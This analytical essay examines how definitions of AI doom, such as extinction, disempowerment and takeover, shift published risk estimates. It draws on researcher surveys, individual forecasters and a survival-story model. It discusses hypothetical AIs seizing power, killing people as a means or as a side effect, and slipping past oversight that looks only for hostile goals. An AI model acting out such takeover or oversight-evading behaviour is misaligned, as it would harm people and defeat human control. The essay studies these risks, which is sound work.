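| Question | Case 2: removes a threat | Case 3: foresees a famine and goes ahead | Case 4: unforeseen mistake | Case 5: obeys a murderer |
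|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI kills 1 million (Manifold) | Yes, unless its operators ignored a known risk | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | No |
| AI disaster kills 10 million (Manifold) | Yes, as malicious | Yes, as reckless | No, if its judgement was reasonable | Probably not, if it was correctly following orders |
| AI catastrophe kills 10% of humanity (Metaculus) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
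| Population falls below 5,000 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No question in the table treats killing as a means differently from killing as a foreseen side effect. The question writers, like Yudkowsky in 2017, evidently found it more important to settle what humans knew, who was in control and how many people died. Those facts are also easier to check, which matters to whoever has to decide who won.

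## How the definition changes estimates of the risk

Joshua Achiam put the chance of everyone being dead by 2032 at one in a million. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of human extinction within three years at 70%. Klainerman (2026) points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Klainerman also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who gave about 50% without a time limit.

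Those three figures describe the same outcome, but many others don't, so people who compare estimates can mistake a difference in wording for a difference in belief. We can see how much the wording matters by comparing the answers similar people gave to different questions, and by looking at individuals who split their own estimate into parts.

### Three questions in one survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey had three versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, each respondent saw only one version, chosen at random.

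| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second event is narrower than the first. If people die because they can't control an advanced AI, then AI advances helped cause their deaths. But if an obedient AI spreads a plague for a murderer, as in case 5, only the first description fits. The second event therefore can't be more likely than the first, yet researchers asked about the second gave higher estimates. A smaller survey in 2022 had the same result, with medians of 5% for the first event and 10% for the second.

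The doubled median exaggerates the effect of the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumped from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more rose from just under half to just over half. The means differ by only 3.2 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the wording probably did make a modest difference.

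One likely reason is that a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people to estimate the probability of a deadly flood anywhere in North America, and another group the probability of a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California. The second group gave the higher estimate. Some of the AI researchers may also have taken "human inability to control" as given, and estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if nobody could control AI.

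Either way, we can't subtract one median from the other to find out how much of the risk comes from loss of control, because that would give all other AI catastrophes a probability of minus 5%.

The format of the question had a larger effect than the named cause. Every respondent also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average for the worst outcome was only 9%, even though respondents had to assume that such AI would exist, which should have raised their answers. In another study, described in the journal version of the survey paper, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. They gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of some other rare events.

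None of the three questions separates extinction from disempowerment. Case 7, in which AIs take power and everyone lives, could count in full. So the survey doesn't show that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction, although people often describe it that way.

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers for comparison. Kauk asked 241 language models the first of the three questions, and their median answer was 10%. When asked for the most likely primary cause, the models chose loss of control in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use. Their answers therefore treat the broad event and the narrow one as nearly the same. But the models were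 probably trained on published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so their answers are better evidence of what people write about AI than of the risk.

### The same question for different people

Estimates can depend far more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which used nearly the same question as the first one in the table. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, so they were probably worried already, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

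In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median was 25% and their mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The organisers had invited people who work on these risks, and one attendee complained that they represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field.

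Several respondents objected to the word "disempowerment". One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that a disempowered humanity might still have a good future. A second wouldn't use the word if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future. A third made an exception for a successor species that people had deliberately put in charge and that kept many of their values. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

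These respondents could agree completely about what will happen and still give different numbers. Suppose they all think there is a 20% chance of case 7, in which AIs run the world roughly as people would have wanted. The second respondent would leave that 20% out of their estimate and somebody who reads the question literally would include it, so a median of such answers isn't the probability of any one event.

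People still disagree about the risk when they are all estimating the same clearly defined event. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about a narrower event, AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and 3% among experts on AI, about eight times as high.

Members of the public also distinguish between losing control of AI and being killed by it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports on a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. At least a tenth of respondents therefore thought loss of control was likely but did not say the same of humanity's destruction.

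### Several estimates from one person

The effect of the definition is easiest to see when one person estimates the probability of several events, as Paul Christiano did in April 2023. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Most people die because of an AI takeover, within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Most people die for any reason, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
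| AI takes over | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future, within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Any of these could be called his p(doom), and the highest is about four times the lowest. The 20% is the 11% in the first row plus 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The 46% is the 22% for takeover, plus the same 9%, plus 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

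Christiano later explained that by "most people" he meant more than half, so none of the four rows estimates the chance of extinction. To get that estimate, a reader has to guess how often an event that kills most people kills everyone. The takeover estimate also includes 7 percentage points for takeovers by later AIs that the first AIs would build. Some of those takeovers could happen after the ten years that the death estimates cover.

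His recent statements describe other events. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The same month he estimated a chance of about 20% that AI misalignment would make normal life impossible within a year.

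That 20% matches his figure from 2023, but the two estimates measure different things. The older one covers ten years that hadn't started yet and counts only futures in which most people die, while the newer one covers a single year and includes futures in which people survive as slaves. He has clearly become more worried about the near future, but we can't tell from these figures whether he now thinks it more likely that most people will eventually die.

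Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, also separated takeover from other AI disasters. According to the newsletter Future Matters, in 2022 the group estimated a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and a 25% chance of one caused by a misaligned AI taking over. The gap may not mean that a third of the risk comes from something other than takeover, because the 38% assumes that somebody builds artificial general intelligence by 2070, while the newsletter states no such condition for the 25%, which covers the period to 2100.

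The newsletter also says takeover makes up about four fifths of the group's overall AI risk. If that applies to the same period as the 25%, the total without the condition is about 31%, since four fifths of 31 is 25. The broader definition then adds about 6 percentage points, and most of the remaining gap comes from assuming the technology will exist.

### How many people a takeover would kill

To turn an estimate of takeover risk into an estimate of extinction risk, we need to know how often AIs that take over would kill everyone. In his 2025 notes on fatalities for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive at the time of a takeover to die, on average across possible takeovers. He gives a 25% chance of literal extinction within 300 years after a takeover. He would count copying people into computers against their will as death.

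The estimates depend on how the AIs take power and what they do with it. Greenblatt thinks a takeover might kill almost nobody, as many human coups are surprisingly bloodless. An AI that is already gaining power gradually has little reason to start a massacre, which could provoke a stronger response and make the outcome less predictable. The danger is greater if the AI is weaker and needs to kill people to be sure of winning, or if there are many rogue AIs, since only one of them has to benefit from mass deaths.

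One reader objected to the comparison with coups. Coup leaders usually want a country to rule, so they lose something by killing its people, but an AI wouldn't need human subjects. Greenblatt replied that rulers of countries whose wealth comes from minerals don't need many citizens either. That weakens the objection, but those rulers still need some people to run the mines and serve in the army, while an AI with enough robots wouldn't need any.

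The main objection is to Greenblatt's claim that slight concern for people could save them once the AI had won. Even if sparing the Earth meant giving up only a billionth of the resources an AI could reach, that could be an entire galaxy. An AI that slightly prefers a world with people in it might want the galaxy much more. The reader who made this argument compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

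Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources even if that share is large in absolute terms. He thinks most people have it, since even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He considers it natural but not guaranteed in an AI. Another reader replied that human minds are only one example, and that we shouldn't expect an AI to share a human value unless we can explain how the AI would develop that value.

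This dispute also affects how much the definition matters. If Greenblatt is right, the estimated probability of takeover is about four times the estimated probability of extinction resulting from takeover. If the AIs would nearly always kill everyone, as people at MIRI tend to believe, the two estimates are almost the same.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, replied to Greenblatt that they seemed to agree on the most important point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best keep people as something like zoo animals. The two could therefore give similar estimates of existential catastrophe after a takeover but very different estimates of extinction.

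Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and said he mostly agrees with Greenblatt about how deadly a takeover would be. Multiplying that 35% by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given a takeover gives about 9%, though the extinction might come long after the takeover. Shlegeris may therefore think extinction slightly less likely than Evan Hubinger, who puts it at more than 10% within a decade, even though Shlegeris's 35% looks much more pessimistic.

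Differences in definition can explain why one person estimates the risk at 10% and another at 40%, but not why a third estimates it at one in a million.

### Extinction that leaves the AIs behind

Even "extinction" has more than one meaning. In a 2025 online debate about which risks deserve more attention, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguished human extinction from total extinction. Human extinction means that nobody in the human lineage is left, including descendant species and people who have copied their minds into computers. Total extinction means the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. If AIs kill everyone and then build their own civilisation, that is human extinction but not total extinction.

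In the debate, people voted on how preventing extinction compares with improving the futures in which "we" survive, where "extinction" meant total extinction. MacAskill pointed out that, under this definition, stopping a superintelligence from killing every human mostly counts as improving a future in which "we" survive. He expected few people to understand this before voting.

In cases 2 and 3, the AI keeps running its factories after everyone is dead. If the AI counts as intelligent life, a person could put human extinction at 9% and total extinction at almost zero. One reader asked whether AI counts as life, and expected a single AI with no consciousness to take over. MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that there would be many conscious AIs after a takeover. Because they disagreed about what AIs would be like, they might also disagree about which events to include.

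Takeover is no easier to define. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute first wanted to ask forecasters about existential catastrophe, broadly defined to include permanent dystopia and the loss of humanity's long-term potential. They couldn't write satisfactory rules for judging whether those had happened, so they asked about extinction and unrecoverable collapse instead. That excludes case 7, in which the AIs are in charge but civilisation hasn't collapsed.

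In a public exchange with the institute, Greenblatt suggested testing whether AIs have taken over by asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. In case 7 they could, however kind they are, so the case counts as a takeover under this test. Applying the test doesn't require knowing what the AIs want.

But people might choose to hand power to AIs and be happy with the result, and few would call that a takeover in the alarming sense. Greenblatt therefore added a second condition, which is met if nobody intended the AIs to be humanity's successors. It is also met if the people who appointed them would later think that better-aligned AIs or continued human control would have been much better. He called it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complex. The second condition also makes it much harder to judge whether an event qualifies, since that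 depends on what people would think of their decision after seeing its results.

### A model that looks for a wish to destroy

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, estimates the risk by listing four ways humanity could survive. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Scientific barriers could prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. People could ban the research. Powerful AIs could have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Or people could reliably detect and disable any AI with the goal of destroying humanity.

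To get the probability of destruction, we multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every chance is 50%, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

The fourth way of surviving, which the three philosophers call oversight, doesn't work against some AIs that could kill everyone. The AI in case 3 has no goal of destroying humanity, so an inspector who looked only for such a goal could examine it perfectly and still miss the danger.

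Changing the example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 12.5% chance that the first three ways fail. Of the dangerous AIs, 40% would aim to destroy humanity, as an end or a means, and 60% would do it as a side effect. Inspectors catch half of the first group and none of the second. Oversight then fails 80% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6), and the chance of destruction is 10% instead of about 6%.

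A forecaster could also make the opposite mistake by assuming that an AI with no wish to destroy humanity is safe. That would remove the 60% that kill as a side effect from the calculation, leaving 12.5% × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Both estimates describe the same world, but the second is a quarter of the first because it leaves out unintended deaths.

The simplest correction is for inspectors to look for plans that would kill people, whatever the AI's reason for them. That would catch the AI in case 3, whose own forecasts show the famine. It wouldn't catch the AI in case 4, which doesn't know that its chemical is dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues say that oversight should be understood to include using weaker AIs to check stronger ones. Those weaker AIs might notice a dangerous chemical that people had missed, but only if someone asked them to study the chemical's effects as well as the stronger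 AI's goals.

The philosopher Leonard Dung made a different criticism. He argued that the model gives only an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list, such as well-aligned AIs restraining the others. Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle and were happy to add that as a fifth way. But they doubted that the missing ways add much to the chance of survival, and compared the model to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you have already considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, you have probably covered most of the reasons the friend might not come.

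Leaving out a way to survive makes the estimate too high, but the gap in oversight makes it too low if the forecaster assumed that oversight protects people from more AIs than it does. The model gives an upper bound only if each of the four chances covers every kind of dangerous AI.

Kate Vredenburgh objected that the model's definition of existential risk leaves out a future in which people live on in permanent misery. Cappelen and colleagues agreed that it does, but they treat definitions as tools chosen for a purpose and think no single one is uniquely correct. They see their list of survival stories the same way and say later work may improve it.

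They also suggested that adding permanent misery wouldn't change the estimate much. If competition with AIs for resources reduced people to bare subsistence, it would probably go on to push them below it, and they would die. This is reasonable if the AIs don't care about people at all. But an AI with the slight concern that Greenblatt describes might use just enough resources to keep people alive, so anyone who finds his argument convincing should expect a wider gap between the estimates under the two definitions.

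Cappelen and colleagues are less careful in their reply when they compare the model with surveys. They say their estimates fit well with surveys that have "estimated the risk of extinction", and cite Grace and colleagues, who asked about extinction or disempowerment. The comparison is still fairly sound, because the model also counts near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy. But a reader who took "extinction" literally would think both sources had estimated the chance of everyone dying.

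### Two forecasters and seven cases

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, estimate the chance that each of the seven test cases happens this century. Their estimates are invented, and we assume at most one of the cases can happen.

| Case | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI wants humans gone | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2. It removes a threat | 3% | 0.5% |
| 3. It foresees a famine and goes ahead | 4% | 0.5% |
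| 4. It makes an unforeseen mistake | 0.5% | 2% |
| 5. It obeys a murderer | 2% | 8% |
| 6. Many AIs crowd people out | 2% | 1% |
| 7. AIs take power and people live on | 8% | 1% |

Three definitions of doom give the following totals.

| Definition | Cases included | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI deliberately kills everyone | 1 and 2 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| AI causes human extinction | 1 to 6 | 12% | 12% |
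| People permanently lose control of AI | 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 | 17.5% | 3% |

If a journalist asks Anna and Ben for the chance that AI causes human extinction, they seem to agree exactly. If the journalist asks about loss of control, Anna's answer is almost six times Ben's. Anna mainly worries about AIs that nobody can stop, while Ben mainly worries about people using obedient AIs to kill.

Anna's first total depends heavily on how case 3 is classified. If knowingly starving everyone counts as deliberate killing, that total rises from 3.5% to 7.5%, even though she considers each case as likely as before. Ben's rises only from 0.5% to 1%. The classification of case 4 affects his totals more. If an unforeseen mistake counts as loss of control, his third total rises from 3% to 5%, while Anna's rises only from 17.5% to 18%.

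No fixed rule converts an estimate of one event into an estimate of another, either. Anna's estimate for extinction is about two thirds of her estimate for loss of control, whereas Ben's is four times his. Someone who knew only that Ben saw a 3% chance of losing control might think he was fairly relaxed about extinction, when he considers it as likely as Anna does.
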